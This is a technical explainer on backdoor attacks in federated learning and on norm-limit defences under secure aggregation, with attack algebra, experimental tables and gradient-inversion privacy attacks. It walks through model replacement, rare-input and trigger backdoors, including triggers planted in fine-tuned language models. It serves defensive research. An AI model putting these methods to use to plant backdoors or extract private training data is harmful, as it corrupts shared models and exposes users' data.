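# Detecting oversized model updates in federated learning under secure aggregation

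## Why a hidden update can carry a backdoor

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people and organisations who hold it. A central server keeps the shared model. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy on their own records and send back only the change in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo collections in mind. A keyboard model learns from everything its users type, including passwords.

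The model changes that participants send in federated learning can reveal private data, so many systems use secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the changes. This also hides malicious changes. A participant can send a change a hundred times larger than anyone else's and so plant behaviour of its choosing in the model that everybody receives. A size check tests whether each hidden change stays below a fixed limit, and it must do so without revealing the change.

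### One round of federated averaging

A client is a device or organisation that trains on its own data. At the start of a round the server picks a random subset of $m$ clients and sends them the current weights $w$. Each client then runs stochastic gradient descent, which means that it takes a small batch of its examples, nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error on that batch, and repeats this for a few passes over its data. It ends with local weights $w_i$. The client's update is the difference $\Delta_i = w_i - w$. The server averages the updates, giving each client a share $\lambda_i$ in proportion to its number of training examples, and adds the average to the old weights:

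$$w' = w + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \Delta_i, \qquad \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_m = 1$$

McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as an average of the local models, which gives the same result because the shares add up to one.

An update is a vector with one entry per weight, or about 1.7 million entries for the small digit-recognising network in that 2016 paper. A norm measures a vector's size. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, so the vector (3, −4, 0) has an L2 norm of 5 and an L∞ norm of 4. Below, "norm" without a label means the L2 norm. The limit, $B$, is the largest norm an accepted update may have.

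The server never observes the training. It receives a vector and takes it on trust that training produced it.

### How one client overrides the rest

Suppose that all $m$ clients have equal shares, $1/m$ each, and that the last of them is malicious. It wants the next shared model to be some model $X$ that it has prepared. Setting $w' = X$ in the averaging formula and solving for the malicious update gives

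$$\Delta_m = m\,(X - w) - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \Delta_i$$

This equation has a solution for every $X$. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) used a similar line of algebra to prove the same for any weighted sum with no zero weights. They concluded that no such rule tolerates even one participant who can send arbitrary vectors.

The attacker needs everyone else's updates to apply the formula exactly, but it can approximate the result without them by sending $m(X - w)$. The new model then becomes $X$ plus the honest clients' share of the average. This error is small late in training, because the honest updates then point in different directions and mostly cancel.

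With 100 equally weighted clients, the average divides every update by 100. To replace the current model with a prepared one at a distance of 5, an attacker therefore multiplies the difference by 100 and sends an update of norm 500. If the server enforces a norm limit of $B = 3$, one client can shift the model by at most 3/100 = 0.03 per round. The server would then have to select the attacker in 167 rounds to cover the distance of 5, assuming the attacker always pushes in the same direction and honest clients never pull the model back. An attacker with five clients in each round can shift the model by 0.15 per round and needs 34 rounds. The limit therefore caps how far each malicious client can shift the model per round, without capping the total distance an attacker can cover over a long training run.

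A check's divisor should be based on the coefficient the server applies to each update, which need not be one over the number of clients in the round. In one task in the experiments described below, the server selected 10 of 100 clients per round but multiplied each update by 1/100, so an attacker had to enlarge its update by a factor of 100 rather than 10. If shares are based on example counts, an attacker with share $\lambda$ has to enlarge its update by a factor of $1/\lambda$. If clients report their own counts, a malicious client can raise its share by overstating how much data it has. Limiting the size of the update does not prevent this, so the server has to fix the shares or cap them.

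People often say "oversized weights" when they mean oversized updates. The usage probably comes from descriptions of the attack as scaling up the weights of the backdoored model $X$, although the formula scales only the difference $X - w$ and then adds the old weights $w$ back. A test on the size of the weights can miss a large update. Because $w$ and $-w$ have the same norm, the test would accept a client that reversed the sign of the entire model, even though that update has norm $2\lVert w \rVert$.

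### What the attack achieved

A backdoor makes a model behave as an attacker chooses on selected inputs, while the model otherwise works normally. The selected inputs may carry an artificial mark, such as a small patch of pixels, or they may be ordinary inputs that share some feature. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) focuses on ordinary inputs. Its attacks made an image classifier label green cars as birds, and a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". An attacker could use the second kind of backdoor to make a phone keyboard recommend a brand.

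Size checks address a problem that originated with their attack, model replacement. The attacker starts from the current shared model and trains it on a mixture of backdoor and correctly labelled data, which keeps accuracy on the normal task intact. In the image task, 20 of the 64 images in every batch were backdoor images. The attacker also uses a lower learning rate than honest clients so the result stays close to the shared model. It then multiplies the difference between the trained model and the shared model by the factor derived above, which was 100 in both of their tasks.

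They measured the attack success rate (which they call backdoor accuracy), the share of the attacker's target inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. When a single attacker was selected in a single round, the rate reached 100% according to their introduction and "almost 100%" according to their detailed results, while accuracy on the main task did not suffer. The success rate then declined at a speed that depended on the backdoor, but even a poor backdoor in the word task stayed effective for more than 20 rounds.

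Data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts its training examples but trains and reports honestly, failed altogether in a single round because averaging dilutes the backdoor along with the rest of the update. In word prediction with 80,000 clients, model replacement achieved a 50% success rate with 8 malicious clients. The paper's introduction gives 400 as the number needed for data poisoning, but its results section puts it at 2.5% of clients, which would be about 2,000. Data poisoning therefore needs 50 times as many malicious clients as model replacement by the first figure, and 250 times as many by the second.

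The result with eight malicious clients is consistent with the single-round test, which used one. The server selected 100 of roughly 80,000 clients in each of 100 rounds, so the eight would be selected once in total, on average, and one selection was usually enough.

The attacker can also use a scaling factor below 100. The update then no longer replaces the model completely, but the success rate stayed high. At a factor of 80, the scaled updates for five variants of the pasta sentence had norms between 26.7 and 89.5, so before scaling the backdoored models were only about 0.3 to 1.1 away from the shared model. Updates were smaller when the trigger words were rare and the target words were common.

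*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the single-round attack on two image tasks. One client among 30 enlarged its update thirtyfold, and one among 40 enlarged its update a hundredfold. Both planted their backdoor when there was no limit on the update's L2 norm, and adding a limit prevented both attacks.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that most such backdoors fade unless the malicious clients take part regularly, and that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world. The documented cases it lists are a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which attackers poisoned through submitted data rather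 than federated updates. However, a server that enrols hundreds of thousands of phones cannot verify that each one is honest, and the attack takes only one multiplication. A defence that leaves it open is therefore hard to justify, even if the attack is rarely tried.

Some attacks need no oversized update. *ShadowFPT* (2026) targets a setting in which clients train only a short prompt for a frozen vision–language model. The attacker optimises a trigger against the frozen part and keeps its update close to the honest ones, and the attack's success rate rises from 19.81% to 90.36% in the main experiment. A size limit loose enough to accept honest updates is unlikely to catch such an update.

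### Why servers hide updates, and what else that hides

If the server could read each update, it could easily compute the norm, compare it with $B$, and shrink or reject any update that is too large. Secure aggregation prevents this check by hiding individual updates, because they leak training data.

Some model updates reveal a user's data with almost no attack. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that if a model takes as input a list of the words present, the non-zero entries of the update reveal exactly which words the user typed. The leak is nearly as direct for a network whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that every input feeds every neuron. When the network trains on one example $x$, the gradient (the direction and rate of change of the error) for the weights into a first-layer neuron equals $c\,x$ for some number $c$, and the gradient for that neuron's bias, its constant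 term, equals $c$. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives $x$. In a batch, the examples' contributions mix, so the division recovers an example only at neurons that no other example activated.

In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) got around this by repeatedly subtracting recovered examples from the gradient, which isolates further examples at other neurons. A server that only observed honest training recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128 from one round. The method needs that fully connected first layer, with a ReLU activation (which outputs zero for negative inputs), and a client that returns the gradient of a single batch.

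Other architectures resist attack better. The more general attack searches for an input whose gradient matches the observed one. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) found that this attack appears unlikely to succeed against modern image models in realistic configurations, even when the batch holds one image. Their conclusion does not cover attackers who have learned in advance what the clients' data look like, or servers that tamper with the model. It is an open question whether the conclusion applies to other kinds of data. For text, *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists work suggesting that language models' gradients may expose sensitive passages.

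The two findings do not contradict each other, because they concern different networks and different attacks. Together, though, they mean an operator cannot promise that a visible update is harmless, and that alone can determine whether a project continues. Valadi and colleagues describe a pilot in which two Swedish healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that such attacks could expose, and the project was not extended.

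Secure aggregation addresses this concern by hiding each update behind a random mask that cancels out in the sum. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, based the protocol on the observation that the server doesn't need the individual vectors, because the averaging formula uses only their weighted sum. However, a single client can override this average.

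Under secure aggregation, the server cannot trace a malicious update to the client that sent it, but it can sometimes detect one, because it can still measure the norm of the sum. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore went a little too far in concluding that detection is impossible too. Suppose 99 honest clients send updates of norm 3 in nearly perpendicular directions, as honest updates tended to be in their experiments. Perpendicular vectors add like the sides of a right triangle, so the honest total has a norm of about 30, and an attacker's update of norm 500 would be obvious. The server could discard the round, but it could not tell which client to exclude, so any one client could ruin every round it joined. But a malicious update of norm 20, nearly seven times the limit in the earlier example, would raise the total only from 30 to about 36, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation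 between rounds.

The standard defences are also hard to apply under secure aggregation. Replacing the average with a median, or choosing the update closest to its neighbours, requires comparing individual vectors, but secure aggregation was designed to compute sums. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) identified this tension between privacy and robustness and suggested that clients could prove, without revealing their updates, that the updates have properties fixed in advance, most obviously a limit on the norm. Efficient proofs were still a research problem at the time. The tension persists, and *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) gives it as a reason to look for lightweight warning signals that leak as little as possible about the updates.

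Asking clients to clip their own updates (shrink them to the limit) does not remove the need for a check, because a malicious client will skip this step.

### The cryptographic tools and the adversaries

Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs while learning only the result. Secure aggregation is the case where the function is a sum. A size check adds a second function that returns yes or no for each client.

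A secret share is one of several pieces of a value, where too few pieces reveal nothing about it. To split the number 7 between two parties, working modulo 100, a client might give 62 to one and 45 to the other. Each piece alone is a random number, but their sum is 107, which equals 7 modulo 100. Bonawitz and colleagues use a scheme in which any $t$ out of $n$ pieces restore the value and $t-1$ pieces reveal nothing, so the value can still be recovered if a few holders go offline. Parties that hold shares of an update can jointly compute its norm without any of them being able to read the update.

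A commitment is a message that prevents a client from changing a value later, without revealing that value to the server. Size checks need commitments because a client could otherwise pass the check with a small vector and then add a large one to the sum.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about a hidden value is true and reveals nothing else about the value. A client that tries to prove a false statement will fail, except with negligible probability. For a size check, the statement is "the vector in this commitment has norm at most 3". The usual building block is a range proof, which shows that a committed number lies in a given interval. Each client produces its own proof and the server verifies it, whereas with secret shares the holders of the shares do the check together.

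The guarantees of these tools depend on how the parties may behave. A semi-honest (or "honest-but-curious") party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may deviate in any way, such as by sending malformed messages, stopping halfway, or conspiring with others. A size check has to allow for malicious clients, because a client that follows the protocol never sends an oversized update. Designs vary in how far they trust the server. Bonawitz and colleagues give one version of their protocol for a semi-honest server and another, with an extra round of messages, that keeps updates private even from a malicious server.

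In secure aggregation, "secure against malicious clients" usually means that malicious clients cannot learn the honest clients' updates. A protocol can fully meet that standard and still add an update of norm 500 to the sum, because clients may submit updates of any size unless the protocol sets a limit.

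## Deciding whether a size limit is the right defence

A size limit stops backdoors that depend on one very large update. It often fails against an attacker who takes part in many rounds and targets inputs that honest clients rarely have. In some published tests, a limit cuts the attack success rate to zero, while in others the rate stays above 90%. Most of the difference comes from which inputs the attacker targets and how often the attacker sends an update.

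### What the limit guarantees

Let $n$ be the number of updates that the server averages in a round, and let $m$ of them come from malicious clients. (In the averaging formula above, $m$ stood for all the clients in the round.) Suppose that all clients have equal shares and that no update has a norm above $B$. The norm of a sum is never larger than the sum of the norms, so the malicious clients' contribution to the average has a cap:

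$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{malicious}} \Delta_i \right\rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{malicious}} \lVert \Delta_i \rVert \;\le\; \frac{mB}{n}$$

Malicious clients can shift the aggregate by at most $B$ times their combined share of the aggregation weight. They reach this cap if each sends an update of norm $B$ in the same direction. The cap applies to the shift relative to a round in which those clients contributed nothing. Relative to a round in which they behaved honestly, the shift can be up to twice as large, because their honest updates might have pointed the opposite way.

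If the server selects clients at random and a share $\varepsilon$ of all clients is malicious, a round contains $\varepsilon n$ malicious clients on average, so the attacker can shift the model by at most $\varepsilon B$ per round on average. This cap doesn't depend on the number of clients per round, so larger rounds make the attacker's influence vary less from round to round but don't reduce its average. With $B = 3$ and one malicious client in every thousand, the attacker can shift the model by up to 0.003 per round on average, and would need about 1,700 rounds to cover the distance of 5 from the earlier example.

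A size limit caps the length of a shift in the model's weights but not its direction, which determines which outputs change. Take a model that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one feature is zero in all the honest clients' data, like a corner pixel that is always black. An attacker can raise that feature's weight without changing the output for any honest input. Honest training won't reverse the change, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to its input feature, which is zero in the honest clients' data. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly, would reverse it slowly. Without it, small shifts can add up over many rounds until the model responds strongly to a bright corner pixel.

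If honest clients have inputs like the attacker's, their training pulls the model back. Suppose the attacker moves the model 0.1 towards the backdoor in each round, and honest clients undo a fraction $r$ of the accumulated displacement. The displacement then levels off at $0.1/r$. At $r = 20\%$ it never exceeds 0.5, but at $r = 0$ it reaches 7.5 after 75 rounds. The size limit controls the 0.1, while $r$ depends on the honest clients' data. Real networks don't follow such a simple rule, but it explains much of the experimental evidence.

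### Early evidence in favour

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) provided early support for size limits in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* They trained a small network to recognise digits written by 3,383 people. Each writer was a client with about 100 images, and the server selected 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s from certain writers, usually 30 of them, as 1s.

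The results on clipping are for an attacker who knows the limit and always stays within it. Such an attacker never sends an oversized update, so it makes no difference whether the server would reject or clip one. The results therefore also apply to a hidden size check that can only accept or reject, provided that honest clients clip their own updates before sending them.

With one attacker in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on the main task, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. The corresponding caps are 0.1 and 0.17 per round. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had norms below 2, so a limit much below 2 would have shrunk many of them. Since 5 was already too loose, the useful range was narrow. The attack also weakened when the attacker appeared less often. Sun and colleagues compared one attacker per round with one every ten rounds (3.3% and 0.33%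 of clients) and concluded that the attack becomes less successful once the malicious share falls below 1%.

In their set-up, honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s from the writers under attack, which gave them a way to counteract the attack. Earlier attacks had kept the target inputs out of honest clients' data. The assumption that honest clients hold such data is realistic for some backdoors but optimistic for others. They also warned that an attacker who plans over several rounds might find a better strategy within the limit.

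### Common and rare target inputs

Lycklama and colleagues investigated why later attacks succeeded despite a limit. They reused the digit task, again with 3,383 clients and 30 per round, and added a task using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos in ten classes. They divided the photos among 100 clients, and the server selected 40 per round. In both tasks, the data differed between clients, as it would in practice.

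Each task had one common target and one rare one. The common targets were ordinary 7s, which the attacker wanted the model to read as 1s, and green cars, which the attacker wanted it to label as birds. The rare targets were 7s written in the European style and planes in Southwest Airlines colours, which the original photo collection does not contain. The attacker knew the size limit and tried three strategies to work around it. The first kept the malicious training within the limit, the second changed mainly weights that honest clients rarely touch, and the third simulated later rounds so that the backdoor would survive them.

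| Attack with a limit in place | Target | Digits | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client, one round | Common | Stopped (limit 4.0) | Stopped (limit 5.0) |
| One client, one round | Rare | Stopped | Stopped |
| One client, every round | Common | Below 10% success | Below 10% success |
| One client, every round | Rare | 50% success after 75 rounds | 50% success after 500 rounds |
| Several clients, every round | Common | Near zero with 2 of 30 clients, above 50% with 8 | Low with 2 of 40 clients, above 50% with 20 |

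Where the table gives no number, the limit was 1.5 times the median norm of the current updates. This limit ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 for photos.

The limit made the largest difference to one-round attacks. Without it, honest clients overwrote a backdoor on a common target within a few rounds, but a backdoor on European-style 7s stayed in the model for at least 200 rounds. A single oversized update could therefore have caused lasting damage. The limit prevented this for both kinds of target.

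Whether a size limit stopped repeated attacks depended on the target. With no limit, an attacker who took part in every round succeeded more than 95% of the time on ordinary 7s and more than 80% of the time on green cars. A fixed limit of 1.0 for digits and 5.0 for photos prevented both backdoors with hardly any loss on the main task. The choice among the three strategies made less than ten percentage points of difference. On rare targets, the attack took time, but the limit did not stop the backdoor.

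Lycklama and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. Honest clients have few examples that contradict a rare backdoor, so the malicious changes accumulate. As an extreme case, they tested images of random noise, which resemble nothing in the honest data. The model learned the attacker's labels for them almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds. A useful model has to learn from rare examples, since some users write 7s in the European style. A limit tight enough to block rare backdoors would therefore also block legitimate learning about unusual inputs.

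An attacker can also make a common input rare by adding an artificial pixel pattern to it. In experiments with ordinary 7s and green cars, attacks that had failed under the limit began to succeed once the pattern was added, and the success rate rose by more than 85% for digits and 25% for photos. No honest image carries the pattern, so nobody else supplies training data for marked inputs. Most published backdoor experiments on images use such marks, so they test the kind of backdoor that a size limit handles worst.

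With several malicious clients in each round, attacks succeeded even against common targets. The cap explains why more malicious clients were more effective, since eight among 30 can shift the average by $0.27B$ per round and two by only $0.07B$. It does not give a threshold that applies to every attack, because the photo backdoor needed 20 of 40 clients, or $0.5B$, to pass 50%.

At these higher shares, manipulating the update gave the attacker only a modest advantage, since data poisoning achieved at least 60% of the success rate of manipulated updates. A size limit therefore pushes the attacker back towards data poisoning. No test of the update's size can detect that attack, because a client that follows the training procedure on poisoned data sends an update of normal size.

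### One malicious client among twenty

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more pessimistic result. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, one of them malicious, and enforced a norm limit. The attack success rate was 90.49%, compared with 99.62% without any defence. The model's accuracy on normal images was 87.93%, so an operator monitoring accuracy would not have noticed the attack. With eight malicious clients, the attack success rate rose to 99.97%. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a single malicious client can defeat any limit loose enough to let the model learn properly.

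Lycklama and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 and put a single malicious client in every round, but their green-car backdoor failed. This may be because the attacks differed in what the attacker knew, how often it took part, its share of the round, and its target.

The attacker's knowledge explains little of the 90% figure, so an operator cannot dismiss that figure as the product of an all-knowing adversary. Fenaux and colleagues' attack on the size limit only scales the malicious update to the limit, which is public in most designs because honest clients need it to clip their updates. The adversary they describe also sees every honest update before sending its own, which would be nearly impossible under secure aggregation, but this attack does not use that information. The two earlier groups also let their attackers know the limit.

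Both attackers were present throughout, so participation does not distinguish the two experiments either. The attackers did control different shares of the clients. One client in 20 can shift the average by $0.05B$ per round, and one in 40 can shift it by half as much. However, Lycklama and colleagues also tested two malicious clients in 40, which can together shift the average by the same $0.05B$, and the green-car backdoor still had little success.

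The target is the most likely explanation. Fenaux and colleagues probably used an artificial mark, because they name BadNet as the backdoor for the same model and dataset, and BadNet relies on such a mark. According to the evidence above, a marked image behaves like a rare input. A looser limit relative to the honest updates could have contributed, since the photo backdoor also succeeded in the earlier experiments when the limit was 30.

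They also argue that any defence that filters or bounds updates has to accept some of them, or the model would never learn, so it will also accept a malicious update that differs little from the honest ones. This is correct, but acceptance does not guarantee that the attack works. The green-car updates passed the limit in every round and still failed to plant the backdoor, because honest clients kept correcting the model.

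The remaining disagreement is about which attacker to plan for. Fenaux and colleagues design for the worst case, as cryptographers do, so that weaker attackers also fail. Lycklama and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice that an attacker could take part in every round, since the server draws each round's participants from a huge population and the attacker would have to control more than 1% of it. Both positions are reasonable, but they apply to different systems. With ten million phones, the attacker would need more than 100,000 of them. In a consortium of 20 hospitals that all take part in every round, a single compromised hospital is enough to create the worst case that Fenaux and colleagues describe.

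### Benchmarks with random selection

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested conditions between these extremes. The attacker controlled 10% of all clients, and each round the server randomly selected 10 of 100 clients for CIFAR-10 and 30 of 3,550 for handwritten characters. The attack lasted 300 rounds, starting after the model had converged. For comparison, the paper also tested an attack in which the malicious clients sent enlarged updates in one round only. The table gives the average attack success rate (%) over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

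| Attack | CIFAR-10, no limit | CIFAR-10, limit | Handwriting, no limit | Handwriting, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, fixed mark | 99.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 0.5 |
| Repeated, fixed mark | 58.2 | 48.9 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Repeated, mark split among clients | 37.8 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Repeated, rare natural inputs | 46.6 | 46.8 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| Repeated, optimised mark (A3FL) | 96.9 | 90.0 | 60.1 | 64.7 |
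| Repeated, optimised mark (IBA) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 98.0 |

The limit practically eliminated the one-round attack but had little effect on most of the repeated ones. The small increases in the handwriting columns may be due to chance. Among the repeated attacks, the limit greatly reduced only the one whose mark the attackers split into pieces, which was also the weakest attack without the limit. After the fixed-mark attack on CIFAR-10 ended, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 127 rounds with the limit, compared with 263 without it.

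The A3FL and IBA attacks adjust the mark itself to suit the current model. Dao and colleagues observed success rates of up to 60% for such marks on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had sent any poisoned update. In those cases the mark exploits weaknesses the model already has, as an adversarial example does. No check on updates, whether of their size or anything else, can remove this part of the success rate.

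Without any attack, the limit lowered accuracy on the handwriting task only slightly, from 74.8% with plain averaging to 73.3%. Using the median of the updates, a standard robust alternative, lowered it to 54.1%.

A 10% share of malicious clients is high for a phone network, where an attacker would have to control a million devices out of ten million. It is more plausible in a small federation, or where an attacker can easily register fake clients. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk for a service that lets anybody join, but a poor one for a large service with strict enrolment.

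### The effect of more attackers

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, measured how much an attacker gains from controlling additional clients. They studied distributed backdoors, in which each malicious client trains on one piece of the mark. Earlier studies had attributed the strength of these attacks to splitting the mark, but had compared several attackers with a single one. Lian and colleagues separated the effect of splitting from the effect of adding attackers by giving all attackers the complete mark and varying only their number.

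In tests without any defence, increasing the number of attackers from one to four, or in some cases to 14, raised the attack success rate in every repetition. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset, the network, the number of attackers and when the rate was measured. On CIFAR-10, with 10 of 100 clients selected at random each round, the rate rose from 51.5% with one attacker to 87.0% with four.

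The number of malicious updates seems to matter more than the number of malicious clients. In a variant with enlarged updates, one attacker who sent four came within 6.1 points of four attackers who sent one each. This suggests adding up the cap over all of training. If malicious clients send $K$ updates in total, their combined contribution cannot exceed $KB/n$. With four malicious clients among 100, 10 clients per round and 200 rounds, $K$ averages 80 and the total cap is $8B$. With one malicious client, $K$ averages 20 and the total cap is $2B$.

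Lian and colleagues also tested four attackers against a defence that clips each update to the median honest norm and adds random noise to the result. The relative cap was $8B$ in each case, but the outcomes differed greatly.

| Dataset | Limit | Success without defence | Success with clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.185 | 92.0% | 0.4% |
| Clothing images | 0.425 | 94.4% | 66.2% |
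| CIFAR-10 photos | 4.791 | 87.0% | 71.5% |

The noise setting was ten times higher for digits and clothing than for photos, so the table can't show the effect of clipping alone. It does show that defences with the same bound on influence can give almost complete protection or very little. An operator who has computed $mB/n$ still has to test the defence against the backdoors that matter for the application.

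### Language models

There is less evidence on language models. Dao and colleagues ran model replacement against a next-word predictor trained on Reddit comments and a classifier of the sentiment of tweets, again with 10% of clients malicious. The attack's success rate stayed above 95%, even for 200 rounds after the attack stopped. They did not test a size limit in these experiments, so the results don't show how well one would defend against the attack.

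*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied the fine-tuning of three language models with about seven billion weights each. Ten clients took part in all 20 rounds, and up to four of them were malicious. One of the defences was FLAME, which groups updates by direction, discards outliers, clips the rest to the median norm and adds noise. In one set of tests, the attacker tried to make the model produce negative statements when a trigger appeared. FLAME changed the average success rate of five attacks from 68% to 74% on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, from 34% to 32% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 24% to 17% on Mistral-7B.

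These tests provide little evidence about a size limit on its own, because FLAME has other components and the attackers enlarged their updates by a factor of only 1.2, which left clipping little excess to remove. They do suggest that attackers who make up a large part of a small federation do not need oversized updates. Chen and colleagues add that the direction of an update reveals more than its size, because honest norms vary with the amount of data and the training settings. Where honest norms vary widely, a limit that accepts nearly all honest clients also lets an attacker send larger updates. The defence Chen and colleagues propose compares the directions of individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server.

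### Matching the limit to the deployment

The case for a limit is strongest when many clients enrol and the server rarely selects each one. Suppose an attacker controls 100 of ten million phones, and the server selects 100 phones at random per round. Over 1,000 rounds, the server has a 63% chance of selecting at least one malicious phone, and one selection can be enough to plant a backdoor if there is no limit. A limit would hold the attacker to about one update of normal size over the whole of training, and none of the experiments above suggests that this would achieve much.

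The attacker would need 100,000 phones to be present in an average round. The limit then makes a promising attack about a thousand times as expensive. But if enrolment lets one computer pose as 100,000 phones, the cost hardly rises. An operator should therefore estimate the cost of creating a fake client before investing in cryptographic size checks.

In a small federation the same members take part in every round, so if a size limit is the only defence, any one of them can still plant a rare-input backdoor. The limit is still worth having because it prevents an attacker from taking over the model immediately. The attacker has to work over many rounds, which gives the operator more chances to notice. But a hospital consortium that distrusts its own members needs another defence as well. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, fine-tuning the model on a small set of clean data after each aggregation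 raised the number of malicious clients needed to defeat the limit from one to four.

Replacing the limit with another single defence is unlikely to help. Fenaux and colleagues also attacked Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours, and one malicious client defeated it with a 97% success rate. The most resistant single defence they tested, which combines three measures of distance between updates, failed against four malicious clients. Both defences also compare individual updates, which secure aggregation makes difficult.

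Anyone judging a proposed limit should check how its designers tested it. Almost any reasonable limit will look effective if the test uses one malicious round and a backdoor for inputs that honest clients also have, such as green cars. A more informative test uses inputs that honest clients don't have, and lets the attacker know the limit and participate in as many rounds as the real system would allow. The designers should also report the attack's success rate over time, since a backdoor that takes 500 rounds is harmless in a model that trains for 100 but a serious problem in one that trains for years.

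## Choosing the norm, the limit and the number format

Cryptographic protocols compute with integers, but model updates consist of fractions. Before building a size check for hidden updates, a designer must decide how clients convert their updates to integers, which norm to limit, and where to set the limit. A poor choice can let an attacker's huge update pass or make honest clients fail, even if the cryptography is flawless.

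### What each norm permits

An L∞ limit caps every entry of an update separately, whereas an L2 limit caps all the entries together. If a model has $\ell$ parameters, the two norms of an update $\Delta$ are related by

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert_\infty \;\le\; \lVert \Delta \rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\ell}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_\infty$$

In a model with one million weights, an L∞ limit of 0.01 lets an attacker change every weight by 0.01, which gives an L2 norm of 10. An L2 limit of 3 lets an attacker change every weight by 0.003 or a single weight by 3. The gap between the norms grows with the number of weights. For a language model with seven billion weights, an L∞ limit of 0.01 permits an L2 norm of about 840.

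The cap on malicious influence in the previous section, $mB/n$, assumes an L2 limit of $B$. An L∞ limit of $b$ permits an L2 norm of up to $b\sqrt{\ell}$, so the cap becomes $mb\sqrt{\ell}/n$. (Lycklama and colleagues give this norm as $\ell b^2$, which is the squared norm.) Setting $b = B/\sqrt{\ell}$ would restore the original cap, but this value is the root-mean-square entry of an update whose norm is exactly $B$. Because the entries of honest updates vary in size, clients whose updates have norms near $B$ would have to clip many entries.

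In the one published comparison on the digit and photo tasks, Lycklama and colleagues found that the L∞ limits below stopped the backdoors on common targets without slowing training or reducing accuracy. The fourth column is calculated from the formula above.

| Task | Weights | L∞ limit | Largest L2 norm it permits | L2 limit at 1.5 times the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 44,426 | 0.01 | 2.1 | 0.24–0.86 |
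| Photos | about 273,000 | 0.05 | 26 | 1.96–2.81 |

The L∞ limits permit much larger updates than the L2 limits that also stopped these backdoors. To make the largest permitted update, an attacker has to change every weight by the maximum amount and can choose only whether each weight increases or decreases. The attack in this test trained a backdoored model and kept it within the limit, so its update was probably much smaller than the largest permitted. The result shows that an L∞ limit can stop a known attack, but such a limit does not guarantee a small shift in the model.

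An L2 limit is the better choice if the designer wants that guarantee. An L∞ limit is simpler to check, because each entry passes or fails separately. A secure aggregation protocol can also enforce both, as *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) does. The L2 limit controls the total shift, and the L∞ limit prevents an attacker from concentrating all of it in a few weights.

### Turning an update into integers

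Commitments and secret shares hold integers modulo a fixed number. Computing on protected floating-point numbers is possible but adds significant overhead, so *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) calls integers the natural candidate.

A client converts its update to integers by multiplying every entry by a public scale $s$ and rounding. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024), a size check for secret-shared updates, uses $s = 2^{15} = 32{,}768$ for updates of norm at most 1. An entry of 0.00123 becomes 40.3 after scaling and 40 after rounding. The norm limit grows by the same factor, from 1 to 32,768. In the paper's notation, $B$ is the squared limit, $2^{30}$.

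Negative entries need a convention. Ma and colleagues treat numbers in the upper half of the range as negative, so 98 stands for −3 in arithmetic modulo 101. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023), another secure aggregation system with size checks, requires entries between 0 and $t-1$, with $t = 2^{16}$ in its main federated learning benchmarks. Clients could fit signed entries into this range by adding 32,768 to each one, and the server would subtract the combined offset from the sum. The L2 check must then use the entries without the offset, because otherwise an all-zero update to a million-parameter model would appear to have a norm of about 33 million.

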